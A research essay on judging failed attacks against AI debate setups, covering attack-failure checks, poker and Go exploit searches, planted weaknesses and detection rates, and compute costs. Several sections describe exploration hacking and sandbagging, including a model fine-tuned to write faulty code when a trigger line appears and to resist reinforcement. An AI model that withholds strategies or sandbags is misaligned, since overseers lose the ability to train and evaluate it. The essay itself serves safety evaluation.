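Researchers who attack image classifiers search for adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Failed searches have misled these researchers many times. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that many defences appeared to work only because the attacks on them had malfunctioned. Even after other researchers published guidelines for testing defences, the developers of 13 new defences overestimated their robustness. Pintor and colleagues list six ways an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, with an automatic check for each. Most of the checks have a rough equivalent in debate.

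The simplest problem is too little training. Two of the flawed evaluations had stopped the attack after 7 and 10 steps. To catch this, Pintor and colleagues track the lowest loss *L* that the attack has reached so far and calculate how much of the total improvement came in the last *k* of *n* steps:

*D* = |*L*ₙ − *L*ₙ₋ₖ| / (max *L* − min *L*)

If *D* is 1% or more over the last ten steps, the attack probably needed longer. For a debate attacker, researchers could use the judge's average vote share instead of the loss. An average over many debates is safer than the best result so far, which tends to rise through luck alone. If the average rose from 2% to 10% over the whole run, and from 9% to 10% in the last tenth, *D* is 12.5% and the attacker was still learning. Brown and colleagues' critic, for instance, was still getting better at catching a frozen liar when its training ended.

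An attack can also succeed without anyone noticing. Pintor and colleagues found that standard attack code in the four most popular Python libraries returned the last image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A debate attacker might likewise find a winning lie early in training and later stop telling it. Researchers can search the training transcripts for false answers that the judge accepted and repeat those debates.

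A method like GRPO can also fail to learn anything when wins are rare. If the attacker wins one debate in 1,000 and the method compares groups of eight attempts at the same question, more than 99% of the groups will contain no win. Researchers can count the groups in which the rewards differ to see how often the attacker has anything to learn from.

Researchers can also make the task much easier and check whether the attacker learns anything. Pintor and colleagues let the attack change the image as much as it likes. It should then always succeed, because it could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. In debate, researchers could replace the critic with one that always concedes. If the attacker still can't learn to win with false answers, either the training has a fault or the judge catches the lies without the critic's help.

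If the judge is noisy, the attacker gets feedback but can't learn much from it. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning through debate is brittle to such noise, and warn that an unreliable judge can reduce accuracy disproportionately. Suppose the judge accepts one lie 10% of the time and another 20% of the time. With eight votes on each, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points, so the less persuasive lie will often look better. With 200 votes on each, the standard error is 3.5 points. Researchers can measure the noise by having the judge reread the same transcripts and seeing how much the ranking changes.

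To find out whether the judge was the obstacle, researchers could replace it with a program that accepts a false answer unless the critic's reply contains one of several known refutations. If the attacker then finds lies the critic doesn't refute, they can test those lies on the original judge. Kenton and colleagues suspected a noisy or stubborn judge when their critic was slow to learn to convince it, but such a comparison would have been more conclusive.

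An attacker that started as a copy of the debater may have failed because the two share blind spots. More training is unlikely to reveal this, but repeating the attack with a model from another family might. Ideally, people would also attempt it.

Finally, the attacker might avoid the winning lies on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that behave this way to study them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code whenever a certain line appeared in the task. It passed about 65% of tests without the line and about 20% with it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing. A lightly fine-tuned version reached two or three times its initial score, but a more heavily fine-tuned version did not improve, even though it could still write good code when the line was absent.

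Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, restored the heavily fine-tuned version's performance in about 100 steps. It works because the model no longer has to produce good solutions itself before training can reinforce them. Jang and colleagues took their examples from a smaller model, so the teacher didn't need to be stronger. For a debate attacker, researchers could collect false but persuasive arguments from other models, fine-tune the attacker on them, and see whether its win rate jumps. They should also run the original reinforcement learning on an ordinary model, to check that the method works when the model isn't resisting it.

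An attacker that tries a variety of arguments is not necessarily exploring honestly. The model with the faulty code produced more varied text than it had before its fine-tuning. Variety does seem to matter, though. On multiple-choice questions, a model that always picked the shortest answer resisted training better than one that picked wrong answers at random, presumably because its attempts were so alike that there was little to compare.

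Jang and colleagues had to train this resistance into their models. They also found that current frontier models, given enough information about their training, sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing exploration but seem much less inclined to act on such plans.

An attack that passes all these checks can still miss a weakness. Pintor and colleagues, who compare their own checks to software tests, say that passing them shows that certain known faults are absent, but that a stronger attack might still succeed.

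### Which debater to freeze in the UK safety case

Buhl and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to "further train Bob while holding Alice's policy constant". If this search doesn't lower Alice's reward significantly, they write, "this is evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking". The proposal is one of several early ideas in their safety case, and they don't say how large a fall would be significant or how strong the evidence would be.

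The reasoning seems to be that if Alice could make a good counterargument but didn't use it during training, the frozen Alice still won't use it. A further-trained Bob can then learn to make the claim that the counterargument would have answered, and Alice starts losing debates. If Bob trains for a long time and Alice's reward stays the same, she probably has no gap like this.

This works only under several conditions:

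- Bob has to search properly. In many set-ups Alice and Bob share weights, so if Alice has been withholding arguments, Bob may withhold attacks too, and her reward will stay stable for the wrong reason.
- Whatever Alice withholds has to leave an opening that Bob can use.
- The judge has to recognise a good attack when Bob makes one.
- Alice's reward has to have room to fall. An Alice who deliberately loses every debate earns nothing, and no amount of training for Bob can reduce that.

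The condition about an opening is the most restrictive. Suppose Alice's usual argument wins 50% of the votes against any Bob, and she withholds another that would win 80% against any Bob. She is exploration hacking, since she avoids a strategy that training would reinforce. But training Bob further can't push her below 50%, so she passes. To find the better argument, researchers would have to freeze Bob and train Alice, preferably after fine-tuning her on other models' arguments in case she keeps withholding her own.

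Each version therefore looks for a different player's missed strategies:

| Frozen | Trained | What the training can find | What a stable reward leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | Refutations of Alice's present answers, and attacks she doesn't answer | Arguments Alice withholds, and lies she doesn't currently tell |
| Bob | Alice | Better arguments for true answers, and lies Bob doesn't refute | Attacks on Alice's present answers that Bob withholds |

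The version that freezes Bob is the right one for finding unrefuted lies. If Alice currently tells the truth, training Bob further gives him practice against true answers, so her stable reward is little evidence about whether he would catch a lie. The version in the safety case suits the payoff argument from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which requires evidence that Bob is close to a best response. A developer with enough compute should run both tests.

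A fall in Alice's reward is also ambiguous. She might have been withholding a counterargument, or she might never have learned it. Or Bob might have learned to win with spurious attacks, as the critics in Kenton and colleagues' work did when they had no word limit. In that case, Alice could fail the test even if she were honest and fully trained.

### A poker program that the attack couldn't beat

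A search for weaknesses in a poker program failed in 2017, when local best response, an attack that had beaten other no-limit programs by thousands of mbb/g, lost to DeepStack. DeepStack had just beaten a group of 33 professionals by 492 mbb/g over 44,852 hands. Earlier programs worked out a complete strategy in advance for a simplified game. DeepStack instead recalculates its strategy at each decision, looking a limited distance ahead and using a neural network to estimate what happens after that. In theory this method can come arbitrarily close to optimal play, but the guarantee no longer holds because the program considers only a few bet sizes to save time.

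The DeepStack team tried the attack with several sets of options. The table shows the attacker's winnings in mbb/g against DeepStack, Slumbot, and the large bot that distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes. Negative numbers mean the attacker lost.

| Attacker's options | Slumbot 2016 | Large bot | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 522 ± 50 | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
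| Two standard bets, in the last two rounds | 4,020 ± 115 | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3,763 ± 104 | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the second round only | 1,227 ± 79 | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The large bot looks safe under some attacker settings and not others, so an attacker's failure under a single setting is almost no evidence that a bot is safe. DeepStack looked safe under all four settings, including the one that targeted the second betting round, where it relies most on its neural network.

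The team concluded that either DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than the other programs, or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search. They added that the experiments don't prove it is flawless. This is a fair reading, but in the abstract they claimed to have shown that their approach produces strategies that are harder to exploit. The experiments showed only that the other programs' exploitability was at least several thousand mbb/g and that DeepStack's was at least zero.

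The attack had already beaten poker programs that grouped similar hands together or rounded unfamiliar bets to familiar ones. DeepStack is designed to avoid those mistakes by starting each calculation from the actual cards and bets. Because the attack had exploited such mistakes before, its failure against DeepStack is good evidence that DeepStack avoids them. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of error, such as bad neural network estimates in positions the attack never reached.

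Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, later rebuilt DeepStack from its published description. Local best response lost to their copy by 536 mbb/g, but Slumbot beat it by 63 mbb/g over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40, so Slumbot may have been lucky. If the result is real, an ordinary opponent that local best response exploits easily beat a program that this specialised attack could not.

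Zarick and colleagues also built an improved program, Supremus, and reported that it was less exploitable than DeepStack because local best response lost more to it (951 mbb/g). This doesn't follow, because a loss of 951 and a loss of 536 both give a lower bound of zero. They had also limited the attacker to folding and calling, the setting in which even the large bot had looked safe. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g, with a standard error of 44, which is better evidence that it is the stronger player, but a match doesn't measure exploitability either.

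### Planting weaknesses and measuring the detection rate

A failed search means more if the same method has found weaknesses that researchers know are there. They can plant some in copies of the critic:

1. Choose a type of lie with a short refutation that the judge accepts, such as the claim that a product of two medium-sized primes is prime.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the critic to answer these lies with a vague objection.
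3. Check that the copy now loses to the lies, that the judge still rejects them when someone inserts the refutation, and that the copy debates other questions as well as before.
4. Give the copy to people who don't know what the weakness is, and have them run the attack with the budget and settings they would use on the real debaters.
5. Repeat this with many types of lie, and record the share that the attack finds.

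This share is the detection rate. If the attacker normally starts as a copy of the debater, here it should start as a copy of the weakened debater, so that it inherits the planted gap and the detection rate accounts for blind spots the two share.

Write *π* for the probability, before the search, that the debaters have a weakness of the kind in question, and *d* for the detection rate. If the attack never reports a weakness that isn't there, the probability that one remains after a failed search is

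*π*(1 − *d*) / (*π*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *π*)

With *π* at 50% and *d* at 70%, this is 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%. If the detection rate is only 20%, it is 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%, so the search has barely lowered the estimate from 50%. To get down to 5%, researchers would need a detection rate of about 95%.

The starting probability matters just as much. In Go, new attackers beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues studied, so someone might reasonably start with a 90% probability that an unrefuted lie exists in debate. A failed search with a 70% detection rate would then lower that probability to 73%.

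The formula treats the debaters as having one weakness or none. If they had three, and the attack had an independent 70% chance of finding each, it would miss all three only 2.7% of the time. A failed search is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread weaknesses than against a single rare one.

The detection rate is uncertain. An attack that finds 14 of 20 planted weaknesses has a detection rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Over that range, the 23% could be from 11% to 35%.

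*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows one way to organise such a test. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared the models and chose the tasks to defeat a blue team of similar size. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them. For a clear win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any innocent model was. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

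False accusations are less of a problem in debate, because the attacker produces a lie that researchers can check. But if researchers mistake a judge exploit for an unrefuted lie, the attack will sometimes report weaknesses in critics that have none. If this happened with 20% of sound critics, a failed search with a 70% detection rate would lower the chance that a critic has a weakness from 50% to 27%, instead of to 23%.

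### Whether planted weaknesses are too easy to find

The detection rate for planted weaknesses may overstate how well the search finds natural ones. Fine-tuning on one type of lie creates a clearly bounded weakness, so an attacker that finds one winning lie soon finds the rest. Weaknesses left by ordinary training may be scattered across unrelated questions. Jang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own models. Simple monitoring detected the resistance, and small random changes to the weights partly undid it, but they say this is to be expected after such narrow fine-tuning.

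Planting is still useful, because an attack that misses easy weaknesses will probably miss hard ones too. A low detection rate on planted weaknesses therefore shows that a failed search means little. A high rate is best treated as an upper limit on the rate for natural weaknesses, and discounted. If natural weaknesses are only half as likely to be found, a rate of 70% becomes 35%, and the probability that one remains after a failed search rises from 23% to 39%.

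Researchers can also test the attack on weaknesses that nobody planted. An early saved version of the critic will have lost to many lies that the final version refutes, so researchers can freeze the early version and see whether the attack finds those lies without help. Self-play went on to fix these weaknesses, though, so they may be easier to find than those that remain in the final critic.

Planted weaknesses aren't always easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. If the critic fails only when an arbitrary code word appears in the question, an attacker could search for years without finding the weakness, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one like it. Planting a range of weaknesses, from broad subjects to narrow types of argument, would show how quickly the detection rate falls as they become narrower. This is more useful than a single overall rate because researchers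 could then say how broad or narrow the weaknesses are that a failed search makes unlikely.

### Larger budgets and different attackers

A detection rate applies only to the budget at which researchers measured it. These invented results show how it might change with more training:

| Relative budget | Planted weaknesses found, out of 20 | Probability that a weakness remains after failure |
|---|---|---|
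| 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 4 | 10 | 33% |
| 16 | 14 | 23% |
| 64 | 14 | 23% |

A search that failed at budget 1 or 4 should continue. Raising the budget from 16 to 64 adds nothing, so finding the six remaining weaknesses probably takes another kind of attacker.

The same kind of curve is worth plotting for the real debaters. If the judge's votes for the attacker's best lie rise from 1% to 2%, 4% and 7% as the budget grows, the attack has failed so far but seems to be improving. A curve that stays at zero is more reassuring but still not conclusive, as Jang and colleagues' model with the flat reward curve shows.

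Suppose researchers add a second attacker from another model family, and it also finds 14 of the 20 planted weaknesses. If the two attackers' misses were independent, both would miss a given weakness 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Researchers can check this against the planted weaknesses. If the second attacker finds five of the six that the first missed, the pair misses only one in 20. If both then find nothing in the real debaters, the probability that a weakness remains falls to about 5%. If the second attacker finds only one of the six, the pair misses five in 20 and the probability is still 20%. The second attacker's detection rate is the same in both cases, so when choosing attackers, it matters more that they miss different weaknesses than that each has a high detection rate alone.

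## The compute an attack needs

More attackers and larger budgets make a failed search more informative, but each one means another training run. For a run of *S* training steps with *B* debates per step, the cost is roughly

cost = *S* · *B* · [(*g* + *t*) · *A* + *g* · *D* + *n* · *j* · *J*]

In each debate the attacker generates *A* tokens, the frozen debater generates *D*, and the judge generates *J* for each of its *n* votes. Generating a token takes *g* units of compute for either debater (assuming they are the same size) and *j* for the judge. Training on a token takes a further *t*, and only the attacker is trained. The formula leaves out the compute used to read text, which is a small part of the total when most of the text is private reasoning that the other models don't read.

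Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate, so *n* is 8. They describe progress as percentages of a run, so the other numbers here are invented. Suppose an attacking proposer writes 4,000 tokens, the frozen critic writes 2,000, and the judge writes 1,000 per vote. Let the unit of cost be one token generated by a debater, so *g* = 1. Training on a token takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as generating it, so *t* = 3. If the judge is a quarter of the debaters' size, *j* = ¼. One debate then costs

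4 · 4,000 + 2,000 + 8 · ¼ · 1,000 = 20,000 units

and a run of 1,000 steps with 500 debates each costs 10 billion units. The attacker's own tokens make up 80% of this, and halving the number of judge votes would save only 5%.

The judge's share could be larger. At the start of one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge wrote 3,000 words per assessment, or about 4,000 tokens. Eight assessments of that length would raise the compute for a debate to 26,000 units. Counting operations also understates generation's share of chip time, because chips usually generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. If generation took four times as much chip time per operation as training, the attacker's share would fall from 80% to 64%.

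### Compared with training the debaters

Both sides learn in debate training. Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer only half of each batch and cut the learning rate to a quarter. They say this is why debate took more training steps to reach peak accuracy. An attacker needs neither change because its opponent is fixed.

With the same invented token counts, a debate that trains the proposer still takes 20,000 units of compute. A debate that trains the critic takes 10,500 if eight critiques share each solution. The average is 15,250, so debate training uses less compute per debate than the attack. The attack uses less in total because it needs fewer debates. Debate training has to run a million debates to give the proposer 500,000 debates of practice, because the other half train the critic. That takes 15.25 billion units, or 61 billion if the lower learning rate also means four times as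 many steps.

The attack therefore takes between a sixth and two thirds as much compute as debate training. This estimate assumes that the attacker needs as much training as the original proposer did, which nobody has measured.

An attack always needs separate weights for the two debaters, but with a common training method, the frozen debater adds only about an eighth to the memory needed to train the attacker. A model in training takes up about 16 bytes per parameter, while the frozen debater takes up 2 because it only generates text. The increase is much smaller than the doubling that Kenton and colleagues note for debaters with separate weights.

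### From one attack to a full test

A test with three starting models, three seeds and both roles needs 18 attacks. It also needs two more runs, one for the control attacker that faces no critic and one for the new critic trained on the winning lies.

| Part of the test | Runs | Cost per run (billion units) | Total (billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking proposers | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Attacking critics | 9 | 5.25 | 47 |
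| Control with no critic | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| New critic | 1 | 5.25 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | | about 152 |

One attack used a sixth as much compute as the higher estimate for debate training, but the full test needs two and a half times as much as that estimate. The full test also needs more runs than Kenton and colleagues' main comparison, which used eight: three without a critic, four with a critic, and one that trained on the correct answers.

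Measuring the detection rate could take even more compute. Running one proposer attack on each of 20 critics with planted weaknesses would take 200 billion units, and running all nine on each critic would take 1.8 trillion.

Researchers could save compute by first giving every attack a tenth of its budget, then continuing only with the most promising. If they continued with two of the nine proposer attacks, all nine would use 27 billion units in total instead of 90 billion. This risks dropping an attacker that learns slowly but would have ended up stronger. Researchers would also have to use the same rule when measuring the detection rate.

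### What attacks on Go programs cost

Wang and colleagues published the most detailed compute figures for a real attack. They measured compute in GPU-days on the V100, an older Nvidia chip, and estimated that KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train.

| Attacker | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-pass trick | 20.4 | 0.13% | 99.9% without search |
| Ring trick, partly trained | 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% at 4,096 positions per move |
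| Ring trick, further trained | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% at 4,096 positions per move |
| Ring trick, final version | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% at 4,096 positions per move |

The shares are upper limits because the figure for KataGo's total compute is a minimum. The last thousand GPU-days of training raised the attacker's win rate by less than two percentage points against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, but by then the attacker was training against KataGo searching up to 131,072.

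Most of the compute went to generating games, and the compute per game rises in proportion to how much KataGo searches. The final attacker used 14% of KataGo's training compute but played less than 2% as many games. Its network needed about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's. In the debate example, by contrast, the attacker uses most of the compute and the frozen critic uses a tenth. The ring attacker saved compute by practising at first against versions of KataGo that didn't search. The equivalent in debate, practising against a critic with less private reasoning, could save at most a tenth of the compute.

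*Approximate exploitability* gives less information about compute. Each of its experiments used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play games and 4 older TPUv2 chips to train the network. The attacker trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 800,000 in the standard AlphaZero recipe. Steps don't all take the same amount of compute, so the attacker didn't necessarily use an eighth as much. The total can't be calculated from the number of chips without the running time.

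There are several reasons not to expect a debate attack to cost 14% of its target's training:

- KataGo learned Go from nothing, while a debater starts as a language model that has already used far more compute than debate training will. Suppose it has 30 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Debate training at 61 billion units adds about 3.7 × 10²¹. An attacker with 14% of the first figure would have nearly 70 times the compute of the whole of debate training.
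- The Go attackers started from random weights, while a debate attacker inherits its skill from an existing model and doesn't pay for it again.
- Scoring a game of Go costs almost nothing and is always right. A judge's votes cost compute, and their noise means the attacker needs more debates to learn the same thing.
- The 14% is the price of an attack that worked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the figure says little about how long to keep searching when nothing has turned up.

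### Testing after every round of training

If an attack finds an unrefuted lie, developers will probably train the debaters against it, and the old result won't apply to the retrained debaters. Continuing to train the old attacker can take less compute than starting again. Wang and colleagues used another 1,154.9 GPU-days to get their attacker working against the patched KataGo, about half of what the original training took. But an attacker that starts from the old trick may keep trying variations on it and miss a different weakness.

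Testing and retraining can also form a single procedure. The double oracle algorithm keeps a list of strategies for each player and solves the game restricted to those lists. It then finds each player's best response to that solution in the full game and adds it to that player's list. It stops when neither best response gains anything.

Suppose both players' lists in rock-paper-scissors contain only rock. The best response is paper. Once paper is on the lists too, both players choose it, and the best response is scissors. With all three on the lists, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy beats it. A self-play learner could cycle through the three shapes forever, but this algorithm keeps the old strategies on the lists. The example is a worst case because the algorithm had to list every strategy in the game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) cite evidence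 in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that in many games an equilibrium needs only a small share of the strategies.

They adapted the algorithm to large games by training neural networks as approximate best responses, and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). For debate, it would work like this:

1. Start with one proposer and one critic.
2. Have every proposer debate every critic, and record the average results in a table.
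3. Use the table to calculate how often each side should use each of its debaters.
4. Train a new proposer against critics drawn with those probabilities, and a new critic against proposers drawn in the same way.
5. Add both to the lists and go back to step 2.

Step 4 is a best-response test. The combined gain of the two new debaters is a lower bound on the NashConv of the current mixture, so each round measures the current debaters while producing the next ones. The bound applies only to the mixture, so developers who release just the newest proposer still have to test it separately. Filling in the table takes far less compute than training. With ten proposers and ten critics, running 500 debates for each of the 100 pairs would use 0.4 billion units. Training the two new debaters takes about 15 billion units per round, so ten rounds would use as much compute as the full test above.

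Lanctot and colleagues warn that the training step can be slow and that each new network may have to relearn basic behaviour. They save time by training a fixed number of generations in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others, which makes the responses less accurate. Starting each new debater from an existing one would avoid the relearning, but the new debater would inherit the existing one's gaps.

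Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, show how much the price of a best response matters. They analyse repeated language games in which a player can call an oracle that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play, with some random noise added to the payoffs. With *N* possible statements, after *T* calls the player's average shortfall from the best fixed statement is on the order of

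√(ln *N* / *T*)

The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of possible statements, so even 10⁹⁴⁰ statements are manageable. Ignoring constants, about 216,000 calls would reduce the shortfall to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the theory counts each call as one unit of time, which is reasonable if a call means prompting a model. If it means training an attacker for 10 billion units, the calls would take around 35,000 times as much compute as debate training.

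Exploitability descent needs best responses even more often. At each step, the algorithm finds the best response to the current strategy and changes the strategy slightly to do better against it. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) prove that exploitability converges to zero in two-player zero-sum games and test the method on four benchmark games. Debate training with 4 million debates in batches of 500 has 8,000 steps. A new attack on both roles at every step would multiply the compute needed for training by about 2,000.

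Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, try to avoid this by training the responses alongside the strategy. The simplest version of this can fail. Suppose one player picks a number *x*, the other picks *y*, and the first wins *xy* from the second. The equilibrium is for both to pick zero, but if both adjust their numbers at once, the numbers circle zero forever, because the second player has to relearn its response whenever *x* changes sign. One of their remedies is to keep several responders, train the strategy against whichever is currently best, and let the others keep learning at a slower rate. This beat earlier methods on a range of games, none of which involved language.

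A developer could similarly train four attackers alongside a pair of debaters, using a few times the compute of ordinary debate training. The debaters might well be harder to exploit as a result, but the developer would still need to run the final test, because the debaters would have had all of training to adapt to those four attackers.

### Who should have the larger budget

Wang and colleagues tracked their attacker's compute to rule out that it was simply the stronger player, and the same reason applies to debate. An attacker with ten times the debaters' training compute might tell lies that only an equally well-trained critic could refute. Those lies would still count towards the lower bound, but debate wasn't designed to work between opponents of such unequal ability.

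Spending compute on the debaters may also be worthwhile. After KataGo had practised on ring positions, Wang and colleagues could still retrain their attacker to beat it, but each point of win rate took more compute than before. They thought it plausible that with much more of this practice, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. New attacks still succeeded after more than a year of such training, so this prediction looks optimistic, at least for Go.

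The argument for a larger attacker budget is about who the attacker stands in for. In a board game it represents an outsider looking for a trick. In debate it also represents the proposer after more training, because training rewards the proposer for any lie that the critic misses. If developers plan to train for another 60 billion units before the next test, a failed attack that used 10 billion doesn't rule out lies that the proposer could find in that time. (The critic will be learning too, so matching the full 60 billion is cautious.)

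Starting with a small compute budget seems sensible, because if the attacker finds a lie, that is convincing evidence of a weakness and a larger attack is unnecessary for now. If the attack fails and developers want to rely on that failure, the attacker should get at least as much compute as the proposer will receive before the next test. The new critic also needs a comparable budget, or researchers may mistake a refutable lie for an obfuscated argument.

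The compute an attacker needs to produce its first confirmed unrefuted lie is also worth tracking as the debaters train. If doubling debate training from 61 to 122 billion units raises this amount from 5 billion to 20 billion, the compute needed to exploit the debaters is growing faster than the compute used to train them. If it rises only from 5 billion to 6 billion, more training of the same kind is unlikely to put such lies out of an attacker's reach.
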